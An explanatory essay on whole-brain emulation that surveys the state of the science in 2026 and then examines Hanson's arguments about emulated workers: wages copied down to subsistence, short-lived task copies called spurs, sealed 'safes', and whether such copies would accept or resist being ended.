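# Work, retirement and self-continuity in emulated human minds

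## What an emulated mind is and why its working life is an open question

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think, remember and act as that person would. Nobody has built one. If somebody did, the emulation could be offered a job in which it would wake up as a copy, work for one day, and then either stop for good or live on at a very slow speed. Economists, philosophers and novelists have explored versions of this offer, and they disagree about whether anyone would accept it and whether anyone should make it.

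In *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, a short essay for readers who find such a world hard to picture, Holden Karnofsky asks you to imagine that you are already an emulation, living an ordinary life, with a deadline coming up at work. A company offers to make a temporary copy of you, Karnofsky's term for a copy that does one job for its original and then ends or retires. You go to bed and wake as the copy, alone in a pleasant hotel room with a video call waiting. The caller is the original, who would like you to write the first half of the report. You can negotiate what happens afterwards. One option is ending, which means you go to sleep and are stopped for good, and the original carries on with none of your memories since copying. Another is slow retirement, in which you join a community of retired copies who live at a small fraction of normal speed. You can also stay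 at full speed as something like the original's identical twin, but then neither of you may ever make a temporary copy again.

"Emulation" has a stricter meaning here than "simulation". *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a technical survey of the field, defines a simulation as a model that gives the same outputs as the brain by any route. An emulation must produce those outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it isn't there.

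That difference matters a good deal for a job offer. If an emulation agrees to a day's work followed by deletion, that is the person's own answer, given for the person's own reasons, whereas the same answer from a chatbot trained on the person's diary is evidence about the diary.

### Copying, speed and storage

The offer makes sense only because an emulation is software. One consequence is that an emulation can be copied. In *The Age of Em*, a book forecasting a world full of emulations (or "ems"), the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes how loading an existing emulation into blank hardware creates a copy, a new mind that starts with exactly the same memories and mental habits as the original but has different experiences from then on.

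In Karnofsky's sketch, the "original" is itself an emulation rather than the biological person. That is probably the usual case, because the scanning methods now under consideration destroy the brain, so the biological person would not be alive to delegate any reports. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a procedure in which technicians fix the brain chemically after death, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each one. Hanson also expects the first scans to be destructive.

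Emulations can run faster or slower than human minds, so subjective time, which is time as the emulation experiences it, can differ from clock time in the outside world. At 1,000 times human speed, a subjective day takes about 86 seconds of clock time, so a copy could finish a full day's work for its original in under a minute and a half. Hanson estimates that the cost of the hardware rises roughly in proportion to speed, probably over a range from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. A subjective day therefore costs about the same at any speed in that range, but a very slow emulation costs very little per clock year. This low yearly cost is why people consider slow retirement a benefit that an employer might include.

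An emulated mind can also be saved as a snapshot, a stored state from which new copies can start. Hanson reckons that emulations could afford to save one at least every five subjective minutes. This makes "stopping" much less definite than it is for a human. An employer can pause a worker and restart it in fifty years, keep the file but never run it, or delete everything. An employer can also keep this morning's snapshot and use it tomorrow to wake the same rested worker, with no memory of today.

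Emulating a brain doesn't require understanding how it works. Karnofsky points out that engineers might be able to run a person's brain on a computer without knowing how to change that person's character, and Hanson likewise assumes that early emulations allow only a limited set of tweaks. These emulations would therefore have ordinary human feelings about work, rest and death, and nobody could simply edit out their reluctance to make them accept whatever an employer wanted.

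Copying also changes psychological continuity, the chain of memory, intention and character that links a person at one time to a person at another, such as you tonight to whoever wakes up in your bed tomorrow. Normally the chain leads to exactly one person. After copying it leads to two or more, which is called branching. On the morning of the one-day job, the original and the copy both remember last night, intend to meet the deadline and have the same temper. By evening each has lived a day that the other has not. If the copy is then ended, one branch ends and the other continues, and people disagree about whether that is a death or something closer to a forgotten day.

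### What the debate takes for granted

Most discussion of the offer assumes that emulation can work, that an emulation would be conscious, and that it would keep the values of the person it came from. Each assumption has serious doubters. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, six researchers at the MIT brain research centre give their views. Davy Deng, who wants to build a digital brain, concedes that scientists have long had the complete wiring diagram of a one-millimetre worm but still have not emulated its brain activity. Alan Jasanoff doubts that even a full map of the human brain would explain why we feel anything. Caitlin Lienkaemper allows that a detailed simulation might be conscious, but doubts that existing only as thoughts on a computer would count as living, since a person is a body as well as a mind. Ila Fiete, by contrast, thinks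 transferring consciousness could be possible.

The best-known argument that an emulation could be conscious involves replacing a brain's neurons one at a time, and Karnofsky's *Digital People FAQ* gives a clear version of it. If someone replaced one neuron in your brain with an electronic device that takes in and sends out the same signals, your behaviour would not change. It would still not change if they went on to replace every other neuron in the same way. At no point could you notice your experience growing dim, because noticing could change what you say and do, and your behaviour would have stayed the same. At the end, your brain would be a computer. If it were then removed from your head and given similar inputs, it would be an emulation as conscious as you were.

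The argument depends on its first step, that a silicon part could do what a neuron does. Long (2022), in *Digital people*, contrasts this with the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's view that the brain's chemical and biological details are essential to how it functions. On that view, no silicon part could do exactly what a neuron does, so the series of replacements could not begin. Karnofsky also relies on a survey in which 56.5% of philosophers endorsed physicalism, the view that everything is physical, and 27.1% rejected it. But the survey question was only about physicalism. Karnofsky himself infers from the result that emulations could be conscious, and a physicalist who agrees with Godfrey-Smith could reject that inference.

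Karnofsky notes that even unconscious emulations would be enormously productive and would believe they were conscious, because they would reason just as we do. They would still accept and refuse offers, and economists could still predict which, but the moral worry about ending them would lose most of its force. Those predictions do depend on the assumption that emulation preserves a person's values. If it kept the memories intact but changed what the person cared about, we could not use anything we know about living people to predict what their emulations would agree to.

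Zanichelli and colleagues survey whether an emulated mind can be built, and do not cover consciousness or the preservation of personality.

### The state of brain emulation in late 2026

No one can emulate a human brain yet, or will be able to soon. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no one had recorded the activity of more than 90% of the individual neurons in any animal's brain at once. The nearest attempts covered about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses, the junctions between neurons, was about one cubic millimetre, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of the neurons in it. A human brain has about 86 billion. According to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?*, a 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang concluded that mapping every synapse in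 a human brain is far beyond present technical and economic means.

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg of Eon Systems, a neurotechnology company in San Francisco, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, put its "behavior accuracy" at 91%. Two days later Eon Systems published a longer and much more modest account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The brain model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, taken from a real fly's wiring diagram. Each neuron is a very simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold. Every 15 milliseconds the program feeds in sensory signals from a simulated body, such as sugar on the legs or dust on the antennae, and reads the activity of a few output neurons. These neurons steer controllers that engineers had already trained to imitate a fly,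 rather than moving the legs directly. The simulated fly walks to food, stops to groom itself, and eats.

The model cannot learn in any serious way. The company's list of what is "largely missing" includes learning, hormones, internal states such as hunger, and plasticity, the changes in connections by which brains store experience. Without plasticity, the model cannot form lasting memories. Even a one-day worker would need lasting memory to recall in the afternoon what it had written in the morning.

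Even the walking is weaker evidence than it seems. Two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a digital fly body and trained the combination to walk. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga suspects any random network might do as well, and that Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agreed that Eon's result is "not a full blown copy of a fly."

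Brain maps have improved since then. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented the largest to date, covering the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly. In November, Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain, which despite its name is not an emulation. It will be an AI model trained on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human brain* (2026). Scans of that kind cannot pick out single neurons, so the project is more like the diary-trained chatbot than an emulated mind that could hold a job.

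*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the technical survey, suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who led the survey, expects a human brain on a computer in the next few decades, but not in the next few years. Karnofsky thinks it could come sooner if advanced AI speeds up the rest of science.

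But AI also undermines an older forecast by Hanson. He supposed that when emulations arrived, other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability, leaving a long era of heavy demand for emulated workers. Human emulation is still decades off and AI already does a good deal of skilled work, so capable AI now looks likely to arrive first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo on the forum LessWrong, gives reasons to doubt that emulations would ever compete with purpose-built AI for cognitive work. This is a much bigger problem for predicting an economy of emulations than for asking whether a person would, or should, agree to be the copy in the hotel room.

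### Would they accept, who would be hired, and is it right to offer?

People who argue about the one-day job often turn out to be arguing about different things.

One question is what a typical person's emulation would accept. A direct test would be to emulate a random person and make them the offer. Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* lists some reasons a copy might accept: it shares the original's goal, it gets a nice retirement, or it regards itself and the original as the same person. An emulation could also consider how it feels about the offer before making a copy, since the copy will start out with the same feelings. Evidence about living people bears directly on this question, at least if emulation preserves their values.

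The emulations that fill the jobs might accept terms that most emulations would refuse. Suppose that only one person in a thousand would agree to work for a day and then be ended. An employer could copy that person's emulation a million times and have an entirely willing workforce, without anyone having changed their mind. Hanson forecasts a similar concentration, with most wages going to copies of about a thousand people, selected by competition from everyone whose brain was scanned. So if a survey showed that most people find the idea horrible, we would still know very little about the emulations that end up doing the work. A cheerful workforce also wouldn't show that the rest of us are wrong to be horrified.

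Neither fact settles what it is right to offer. A worker may accept gladly because an employer searched for the rare mind that would, or because whoever runs the server controls everything it sees and feels. The original may also have given prior consent, agreeing before the copy existed, and the copy may wake up feeling that it never agreed to anything.

In the *Digital People FAQ*, Karnofsky, who also wrote the hotel-room sketch, imagines laws under which every new emulation is guaranteed a reasonably long existence, copies have their own rights and owe their creators nothing, and server owners must stop running anyone who asks to stop. Under those laws, nobody could create a copy on the condition that it end after a day. A copy could still finish its half of the report, decide that it had done enough, and ask to be stopped.

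## Uploads copied until wages fall to subsistence

Once employers can copy workers, the supply of labour depends on how much hardware there is, and hardly at all on how many people grow up and learn a trade. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) argues that emulations, which it calls uploads, would then multiply until most of them earned a subsistence wage, just enough to cover the cost of running them. Those that flourished would value life "even when life is hard or short".

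Thomas Malthus made a similar argument about humans, that their population grows until it has used up any gain in wealth. Humans have escaped this for a few centuries because wealth has grown faster than the population. Emulations might not, because their numbers could grow as fast as factories could build hardware for them.

### The contract lawyer

Hanson's main example is an emulated contract lawyer who is indifferent to having copies of herself around. Someone offers to pay for a copy. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start without them. She might well agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which depends largely on whether a contract lawyer's wages would give it some minimum standard of living. The copy could even start life in debt for its own hardware, provided its wages also covered the repayments.

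A contract lawyer who has agreed to be copied once can agree again. A copy needs no childhood or law school, so it can start work immediately, and she and her copies can keep making more until wages fall to the lowest income at which she would agree to another. Hanson allows that many emulations, perhaps most, would not reason this way, but those who refuse will still compete for work with the copies of someone who agreed. There are then more contract lawyers than before, but many of the original ones are out of work, and a large share of those still working are copies of her.

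Emulations could also push down wages in trades that none of them has practised. If the wage exceeds what an emulation would accept plus the cost of learning the job, a lender can profit by funding copies to learn it. Hanson lists some things that would slow this down. Early emulations would lack good bodies, so janitors would keep their jobs for longer than programmers. A million copies of one person may also be short of new ideas. And people learn most jobs by working alongside colleagues, who at first would mostly be humans and would seem painfully slow to a fast emulation.

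Wages could fall until no capable emulation thinks another copy is worth making at the going rate, or until any further cut in living standards would damage an emulation's work so much that it could no longer pay for itself. Hanson concedes that people's present values would stop the fall early, since few of the people who would make productive emulations would work for subsistence pay. But each round of copying increases the share of emulations descended from people willing to accept it. Investors would speed this up by looking for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", who are most likely to repay a loan.

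A family of copies can fail by copying itself so recklessly that it goes broke, or so little that it shrinks as a share of the population. In the long run, selection therefore favors families that spend money where it brings a return, not those that live in the greatest possible poverty. These families pay for leisure only as far as it keeps them productive. Hanson expects children to fare badly under this rule, because copying a trained adult is much cheaper than raising a child.

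### The wage condition, with numbers

Hanson later gave a more exact account of where wages would settle, in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* The wage for a type of job falls to the sum of three costs:

wage = running cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + extra payment

The running cost covers renting and powering the hardware. The extra payment is the amount needed, beyond the other two costs, to get two productive emulations to compete for that type of job.

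Suppose that running an emulation costs $10,000 per subjective year. Training a first-rate contract lawyer costs $1 million, and each copy then works for ten years, so a single copy would have to recover $100,000 of training cost every year. Suppose also that the extra payment is $2,000 a year. Ignoring interest, the yearly wage depends on the number of copies like this:

| Trained copies | Training cost per copy per year | Yearly wage |
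|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $112,000 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $13,000 |
| 10,000 | $10 | $12,010 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.10 | about $12,000 |

Copying has almost eliminated the cost of expertise. A human lawyer's fees cover years of study, and so do the first emulated lawyer's, but the hundredth copy's fees cover little more than the hardware and the $2,000.

The $2,000 is set by the person with the second-lowest asking price. Suppose three people could do the job equally well, and Ana would let her copies work for $500 a year above cost, Ben for $2,000, and Carla for $60,000. If only Ana and Carla were available, Ana's copies could agree among themselves to hold out for nearly $60,000. With Ben available too, they have to stay just below $2,000. They can fill every post at that price and still earn more than Ana would have settled for, so Carla and anyone else who wants as much as she does get no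 work.

The two capable people willing to accept the worst terms therefore set the terms for everyone. Suppose only one person in a million would accept them. In a world of eight billion, that is still 8,000 people, and if one in a hundred of those would make a good contract lawyer, there are 80 candidates for a market that needs two. Almost everyone could refuse, and every post would still be filled.

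But "capable" matters as much as "willing". Hanson specifies in a footnote that he means wages per unit of output, not per hour. If Carla did three times as much work as Ben each year and cut her demand to $20,000 above cost, an employer would pay her $30,000 for work that would cost $36,000 from Ben's copies. A reluctant person can therefore stay in the market by being very productive, at least until someone equally productive and less reluctant enters it.

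Hanson expects total wealth to rise even as wages fall, and thinks that ordinary humans who own shares in the firms lending to emulations could stop working and still get richer. He recommends taxing emulations rather than banning them, and using the money to compensate whoever loses out. He admits that, if each copy is counted separately, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

### What the argument needs

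Both copying and finding the right person to copy have to be cheap. If one person in a million is willing, an employer who scanned a thousand people at random would have about one chance in a thousand of finding one. The argument works only if recruiters search for willing people or willing people come forward. Both seem likely, since a lender can make a fortune from the right candidate, and people who hate the idea of being copied will mostly stay away from the scanner. Willing people may also be much more common than one in a million. A commenter in *Superintelligence 18*, a LessWrong reading-group discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, thought plenty of people would already consent to being copied with almost no assurances about what would happen to the copy.

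The law also has to permit it. A government could set a minimum wage for emulations or cap the number of copies, and Hanson told io9 that minimum wage laws could keep pay up. But he expected places with such laws to lose business to places without them, and employers to evade them with hidden copies, so that enforcement might have to be draconian. These problems suggest that regulation would be hard, but they don't show that it would fail. Lending would probably be easier to regulate. Under the laws Karnofsky imagines, copies owe their creators nothing, so an investor who paid for the contract lawyer's copy could never collect repayment and would presumably not pay for another.

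The last requirement is that willingness survives copying, which is a problem for the commenter's example. According to *Superintelligence 18*, the obvious people to consent are egoists who don't identify with their copies. Such an egoist would agree to anything, because a copy will do the work. But the copy is an egoist too, and it has to do the work itself. Carl Shulman, writing about groups of emulations copied from one saved mind, notes that copies initially share the motives, loyalties and dispositions of the saved version. The employer therefore needs to copy someone who is willing to do the work herself. Ana's copies will turn up and draft contracts if Ana would have done so for the same money. They may not if she was only willing to send someone else.

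### A thousand clans and a twelve-hour day

*The Age of Em* puts figures on the essay's predictions. Hanson expects most wages to go to about a thousand "clans", his word for all the copies of one original human, though on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show he put the number at a "few hundred". He estimates that almost all wages would fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once about a thousand scanned people were competing for jobs and engineers had about a thousand useful tweaks to apply to their minds.

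At a factor of four, running costs of $10,000 would allow a wage of up to $40,000, and an emulation earning that much could spend three-quarters of it on other things. Hanson does not expect squalor even near the bottom of the range. Emulations would need no food, and virtual surroundings cost little compared with running a mind, so they could be poor without suffering hunger, sickness, dirt or physical pain. A 2016 review of Hanson's book on the blog Bayesian Investor argues that one could just as well call them rich people with high living expenses.

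Emulations would have little free time. Hanson expects them to work perhaps 12 hours per subjective day, because their wages must also pay for the hardware they use while sleeping or watching films. At $10,000 a year, a subjective day costs about $27, which comes to $3.42 per hour of work over an eight-hour day and $2.28 over a 12-hour day. An emulation that can work 12 hours without getting sloppy can therefore undercut those who work eight by a third. A copy that never rests costs even less per hour of work, which is why Hanson expects copies made for one short task to do most of the work. The 12-hour figure is a guess at how long emulations could work before tiredness cancelled the savings, and no one has measured it in emulations, but the arithmetic does favor longer days.

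### Does wanting to live make a life good?

Hanson's lawyer agrees to be copied only if she thinks the copy will find its life worth living. A critic on LessWrong argued, in a post about emulations that love life and are unhappy, that willing emulations wouldn't necessarily have good lives. Competition weeds out emulations that don't want to go on living or won't work for the going wage, but not miserable ones whose misery doesn't spoil their work. We would therefore expect the remaining workers to want to go on living whether or not their lives were good.

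Subsistence wages make this worse, because an emulation whose pay exactly covers its hardware can't afford a bad month. Hanson's essay describes copies that run out of money and face eviction from their brains and bodies. If competition has filled the world with minds that badly want to live, the copies facing eviction will badly want to live too.

Hanson replied to the critic that many endings need not cause much terror, because that depends on how emulations think about ending. He begins his positive case by asking whether the lives of the workaholics around you are worth at least a tenth as much as typical human lives. Most people would say so, and few would tell a workaholic friend that it would have been better never to have been born. A trillion lives worth a tenth of a typical one are together worth as much as a hundred billion typical lives, more than ten times the number of people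 now alive. Hanson has said that adding trillions of such lives to the humans who would exist anyway sounds good to him.

He also points out that nearly every animal, and nearly every human until a few hundred years ago, lived near subsistence. If such a life isn't worth living, then hardly any of our ancestors had lives worth living. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib, quotes this passage as an example of how Hanson's attempts to calm his readers backfire. The comparison isn't reassuring, because it implies that readers' descendants will live as nearly all animals have.

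The comparison with our ancestors also leaves out the children, festivals and free time in winter that subsistence farmers had. In his 1994 essay, Hanson predicts that competition will remove children and any "frills" that don't pay for themselves, and those may have been a large part of what made a farmer's life worth living.

The workaholics are a better comparison, but their hours don't show why they work them. Some people love their work, and others work to avoid being alone with their thoughts. A human workaholic can usually cut back and tends to gain money or standing, while one of a million identical contract lawyers would gain neither. As for the sum, the critic answered that he would rather future lives were better than more numerous. The trillions won't persuade someone who doesn't think that many thin lives are better in total than fewer rich ones.

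People often stay alive for the sake of others, or because they fear dying, even when they think poorly of their own lives. Emulations might do the same, so Hanson couldn't show that their lives are good just by pointing out that *The Age of Em* expects them usually to have a right to suicide.

The critic seems right that willingness doesn't establish welfare, and selection makes it weaker evidence still. You learn something when an ordinary person says that life is worth living, but not when an employer has searched eight billion people for those who would say so on these terms. This doesn't show that the lives would be bad. If people who enjoy drafting contracts draft better ones, competition will favour them, and Hanson does expect the successful clans to be agreeable, mindful and low in neuroticism. But competition wouldn't favour enjoyment in jobs where dread produces work as good as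 enthusiasm does. In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* quotes, Hanson writes that if you study the details and still want to disown your descendants, he can't confidently say you are wrong.

### If AI comes first

The 1994 scenario begins in a world where nobody has managed to write human-level AI. Hanson expected this because he had asked veteran AI researchers how far their own subfields had come in twenty years. He told io9 that they typically said five to ten per cent of the distance to human ability, with no sign of speeding up. At that rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries.

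The forecast failed because it was based on a constant pace, and AI sped up instead. Hanson's choice of a lawyer for the wage argument is somewhat ironic, because in a footnote to the 1994 essay he suggested that the computers of the day might already be good enough to run a slow AI, and gave a contract lawyer as the example.

Hanson had not given up the premise by 2024, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, an entry in an AI safety FAQ. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human mental work.) The entry gives a reason to doubt him that doesn't depend on recent progress. Learning to model the parts of a brain well enough to copy a whole one will teach researchers a lot about how brains work, and that knowledge would probably let engineers build a brain-like AI before they could reproduce a particular person exactly.

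Cheap AI changes the result of the wage condition because it limits what anyone will pay. Suppose an AI system does a year of contract law for $3,000. Ana's copies cost $10,000 a year in hardware alone, so they won't be hired, however willing they are to work. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies similar reasoning to ordinary people. If AI can substitute for humans in every task, and another input to production is scarce and slow to expand, human wages could drop below what it costs to keep a human alive. Emulations cost less to keep than humans, but their wages could also fall below that lower cost.

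In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson answers that AI is unlikely to arrive in one enormous leap by a single team, so there should still be plenty of jobs for emulations when they come. He thinks his scenario would remain "pretty relevant" even if working emulations collected only 10% of world income. But gradual progress can replace workers just as thoroughly over decades, and human emulation is still decades away, so 10% looks optimistic.

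The argument about who gets the jobs holds up much better because it doesn't depend on a large economy. Suppose the only work left for emulations is a few thousand jobs for clients who insist on a human mind. Ana's copies could fill all of them, and the terms would still be those she and Ben would accept. A smaller market is, if anything, easier to fill with copies of a few unusual people. In Hanson's world, refusing to be copied means leaving what he calls a "rich but marginalized lineage" while other people's copies take over the economy. But if AI is doing most of the work anyway, Carla gives up very little by refusing.

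## Copies made for one task and then ended

In the wage argument, each copy of the contract lawyer starts a career, but Hanson expects most of the work to be done by short-task copies, which he calls spurs. An emulation makes a spur of itself at the start of a workday. By the end of that day the spur has retired or ended, and the original gets none of the spur's new memories. Many spur tasks would take about one subjective hour, which is 3.6 seconds of clock time at 1,000 times human speed, the speed he considers typical. He told MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that most emulations would be spurs lasting "only a few hours before they end or retire".

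The simplest spurs run errands. In the conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) gives the example of a copy that stands in line at the DMV, the American office that issues driving licences. The copy finishes an hour or a day later and ends, while the original gets on with something else. In shared virtual rooms, spurs would be hidden by default, though anyone could ask to see them.

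### Where the saving comes from

Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. Counting hardware hours gives the same range. An emulation that works eight hours a day uses three hours of hardware time for each hour of work, and one that works twelve uses two. A spur uses only one, because it runs only while it works. At the running cost given earlier, $10,000 per subjective year, an hour of hardware time costs $1.14.

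| Worker | Hours worked | Hardware hours used | Hardware cost per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works 8 hours a day | 8 | 24 | $3.42 |
| Works 12 hours a day | 12 | 24 | $2.28 |
| One-hour spur, ignoring the original's rest | 1 | 1 | $1.14 |
| Plumber with a thousand copies | 2,000 | 2,022 | $1.15 |

The spur still needs to start fresh, and it does so because the original slept. Somebody has to pay for that night's sleep, so the saving depends on sharing it among many spurs. If the original rests for R hours and then N copies each work for w hours, the hardware hours needed for each hour of work are:

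1 + R ÷ (N × w)

The plumber in the table comes from Hanson's talk. Every morning he becomes a thousand copies, each of which does a two-hour plumbing job. All but one then end, and the remaining copy takes the rest of the day off. He remembers a life of two-hour workdays, yet almost 99% of the hardware's time goes to plumbing. If he worked the same two hours without making copies, R would be 22 and N would be 1, and each hour of plumbing would take twelve hours of hardware time.

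An employer could instead speed up a worker during its time off, so that a full day's leisure took about two minutes of clock time. The employer would wait less but save hardly any money, because a subjective day costs about the same to run at any speed.

The figure of one hour comes from research on mental fatigue. *Book Review* (2016), on the blog Slate Star Codex, quotes Hanson's estimate that fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% per minute and that rest restores it at about 1% per minute. After an hour, a worker is about 6% below its best and needs a six-minute break, which a spur avoids by ending then. If performance kept falling at the same rate, a spur that worked for twelve hours straight would finish 72% below its best, so an employer would do better to start a fresh one.

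### What the original doesn't learn

Hanson assumes that, at least in the early period, nobody can merge two minds once they have diverged. A spur can hand over its finished work and leave notes, but any skill it gained is lost when it ends. The plumber remembers only 730 of the 730,000 hours of plumbing his copies do in a year.

A spur's inability to remember earlier tasks may not matter much for blocked drains. It matters more in a long lawsuit, where every new spur would have to read the file again. A spur costs half as much per hour as a worker with a twelve-hour day, so it stops being cheaper once remembering yesterday's work would let that worker finish today's in less than half the time. Against a worker with an eight-hour day, the threshold is a third of the time.

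Another example from the talk is a software developer who designs a large program and then splits into copies, one for each module. Each copy splits again, one for each part of its module. As each piece passes its tests, most of the copies that worked on it end, until one developer remains who has, in a sense, written the whole system. With ten modules of ten parts each, she remembers the overall design, the design of one module and writing one of the hundred parts. If a bug turns up in any other part, she will have to read code she doesn't remember writing, although the copy who wrote it thought exactly as she does.

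### Jobs that need the copy to end

Ending a spur after an errand only saves money, but some other jobs depend on the spur ending. A spur could audit a company's private accounts, report whether they were honest, and end without telling a competitor what was in them. Hanson suggests similar uses in counselling and in policing, where a spur could search someone's private records and report only the crimes it found.

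But an auditor could still slip a secret into its report. Hanson's remedy is the "safe", a sealed space that two spurs enter and that returns a single bit of information, such as a yes or a no. *Bits Of Secrets*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, explains it with an example. You want to persuade an associate to stay away from a party because one of their exes will be there, but telling them so would reveal that the ex is in town and friendly with the host. You each make a copy, and both copies enter the safe. Your copy explains everything, and the associate's copy decides whether your advice is good. The safe then sends out the yes or no and erases everything inside, so the associate learns whether to go to the party without learning the reason.

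Information can leak out in other ways. Your suggesting a safe is itself a clue. If the safe reported how long the conversation took, or how sure the associate's copy was, that copy could use those details to send a coded message. Hanson therefore wants every safe to run for a standard time with access to the same wide range of sources. Your copy might also threaten the associate's copy by saying you have arranged to hurt the associate unless the answer is yes. Hanson deals with this by adding an independent judge who can make the safe return "void", which makes three possible answers and so slightly more than one bit of information.

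He thinks people could use safes to convince investigators that they had no stolen goods, or voters that they meant well. Someone could also prove to a date that they had been thinking about them, by showing the date's copy a video of their recent activities. To save money, people could bet on a safe's result and run only a small share of the safes they bet on.

This works only if the associate's copy cares about the associate, since the copy itself will never go to the party. The copy in the safe also has almost no way to object. If it decided halfway through that it didn't want to end, it could send out only one bit, and everyone outside would take that bit as advice about the party.

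### Teams that start and end together

Spurs make friendship awkward. If you get to know a colleague at ten o'clock and she ends at noon, her other copies won't remember you. Hanson raised this problem in his talk, along with the question of which copies of your friends to invite to a party. His solution is to copy a whole team at once, perhaps a hundred or a thousand people, including their friends and lovers, and later end or retire the team together. A team would usually include only one copy of each person, since working alongside yourself would be a bit weird.

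*The Age of Em* mostly limits this arrangement to mass-labour markets, where employers want many workers of the same kind. Teams there would almost never break up, and their members would socialise mainly with one another. In niche markets, colleagues would coordinate less on when to start and retire.

Ending a whole team at once means that no teammate has to grieve, but it also gives each member more to lose. Hanson expects newly copied teams to develop their own cultures quickly, and expects most emulations to put more energy into identifying with their job, team and associates than with their clan. When a team ends, its members' other copies can continue their trades, but the team itself is lost. And if a thousand people are due to end at the same time, they all have the same reason to refuse at that moment and could do so together.

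### What Hanson predicts emulations will think

Hanson writes that emulations will see making a copy that ends after a short task as "a part of them they choose not to remember", and will not regard it as death. The emulation that makes the copy is the one that chooses. The copy, or spur, begins with the same attitude, but the arrangement works smoothly only if it still has that attitude when it is about to end.

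He supports the claim with a comparison to software, quoted in *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book. Erasing one of many copies of a valuable program loses very little, though erasing the last copy may be an enormous loss. By analogy, emulations could usually see the deletion of a copy made a few hours ago as "a rather small loss". The comparison works well for the clan, which keeps nearly everything it had, but less well for the spur, which can have a view about being erased, unlike a copy of a spreadsheet program.

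Hanson predicts that emulations will come to believe that no one dies when a copy is ended after a day that nobody will remember. They could all believe this and still be wrong. Hanson told MIT IDE that he was describing a likely scenario, not advocating it.

Hanson's prediction rests mainly on selection. *Book Review* calls the truth of the belief "almost irrelevant" to the forecast, because at least some emulations will hold it, and they will be the ones who volunteer to make spurs. *My attitude towards death* (2022), a post on the blog Thinking Complete, applies the idea to human intuitions. People may feel that a duplicate wouldn't really be them because humans evolved in a world without duplicates. If evolution continued in a world that had them, people could come to care about the survival of some copy of themselves instead of their own. This makes Hanson's prediction more plausible,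 but it also makes the emulations' agreement weaker evidence that they are right. If selection would produce the belief whether or not it was true, a trillion emulations who hold it are little more evidence than one, and our own horror at the idea may be weak evidence for the same reason.

Selection acts on what emulations do, and the same behaviour can come from different beliefs. An emulation that sees being ended as death, and accepts it out of loyalty to its clan, does as much work as one that sees it as forgetting an afternoon. *Seq Rerun When Life Is Cheap Death Is Cheap*, a forum summary of an earlier post on this theme, argues that human cultures have adapted even to genocide and that emulations would probably adapt too. But people who lived through mass killings generally still believed that the victims had died. Emulations might likewise get used to being ended and still call it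 death. So the argument from selection supports the prediction that spurs will do their jobs more strongly than the prediction about how they will think of being ended.

### Spurs that stall or resist

A spur that runs for an hour has time to change its mind about ending. The original decided to make the spur while looking forward to an evening off, but five minutes before the end, the spur has no evening to look forward to. Reason responds "Really?" to Hanson's remark about small losses and sees a huge potential source of conflict, since every spur would be a fully aware mind with its own identity. Hanson conceded in his 2012 talk that frequent endings "might be stressful for them".

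Even a spur that feels no dread might not work very hard. Human workers who dislike their jobs usually do them tolerably well because they want the pay or fear being fired. A spur will never spend its wages, and threatening to end it early is little use when it will end soon anyway. It could spend its remaining time idle. *Book Review* mentions a song by Zack Davis about an emulation that drafts contracts, and raises the possibility that the emulation might start wondering about philosophy while it works.

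Employers could tolerate a lot of this. If half of all spurs did nothing, the hardware cost of a useful hour would double to $2.28, the same as for a twelve-hour worker. Deliberate harm is more serious. Reason points out that would-be rebels would have only as much energy and computing time as their task required, so they would have little chance to work out an escape. But a resentful spur could put a ruinous clause into a contract without planning an escape. An employer could have a second spur check every contract, but if checking took as long as drafting, this would also eliminate the whole saving over a twelve-hour worker.

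The strongest reply to these doubts is that each clan would have an enormous record of how its spurs had behaved, and clans with bad records would lose business. This reply is not very reassuring for the early years, when no clan would have a record.

### What a firm or clan could do

A spur cannot be punished after it ends, so Hanson suggests holding the other copies in its clan responsible for what it did. This gives the clan a reason to police its members, and it gives a spur that cares about its clan a reason to do good work even in its last minute. The penalty does not deter a spur that has stopped caring about the other copies, although it does compensate the client.

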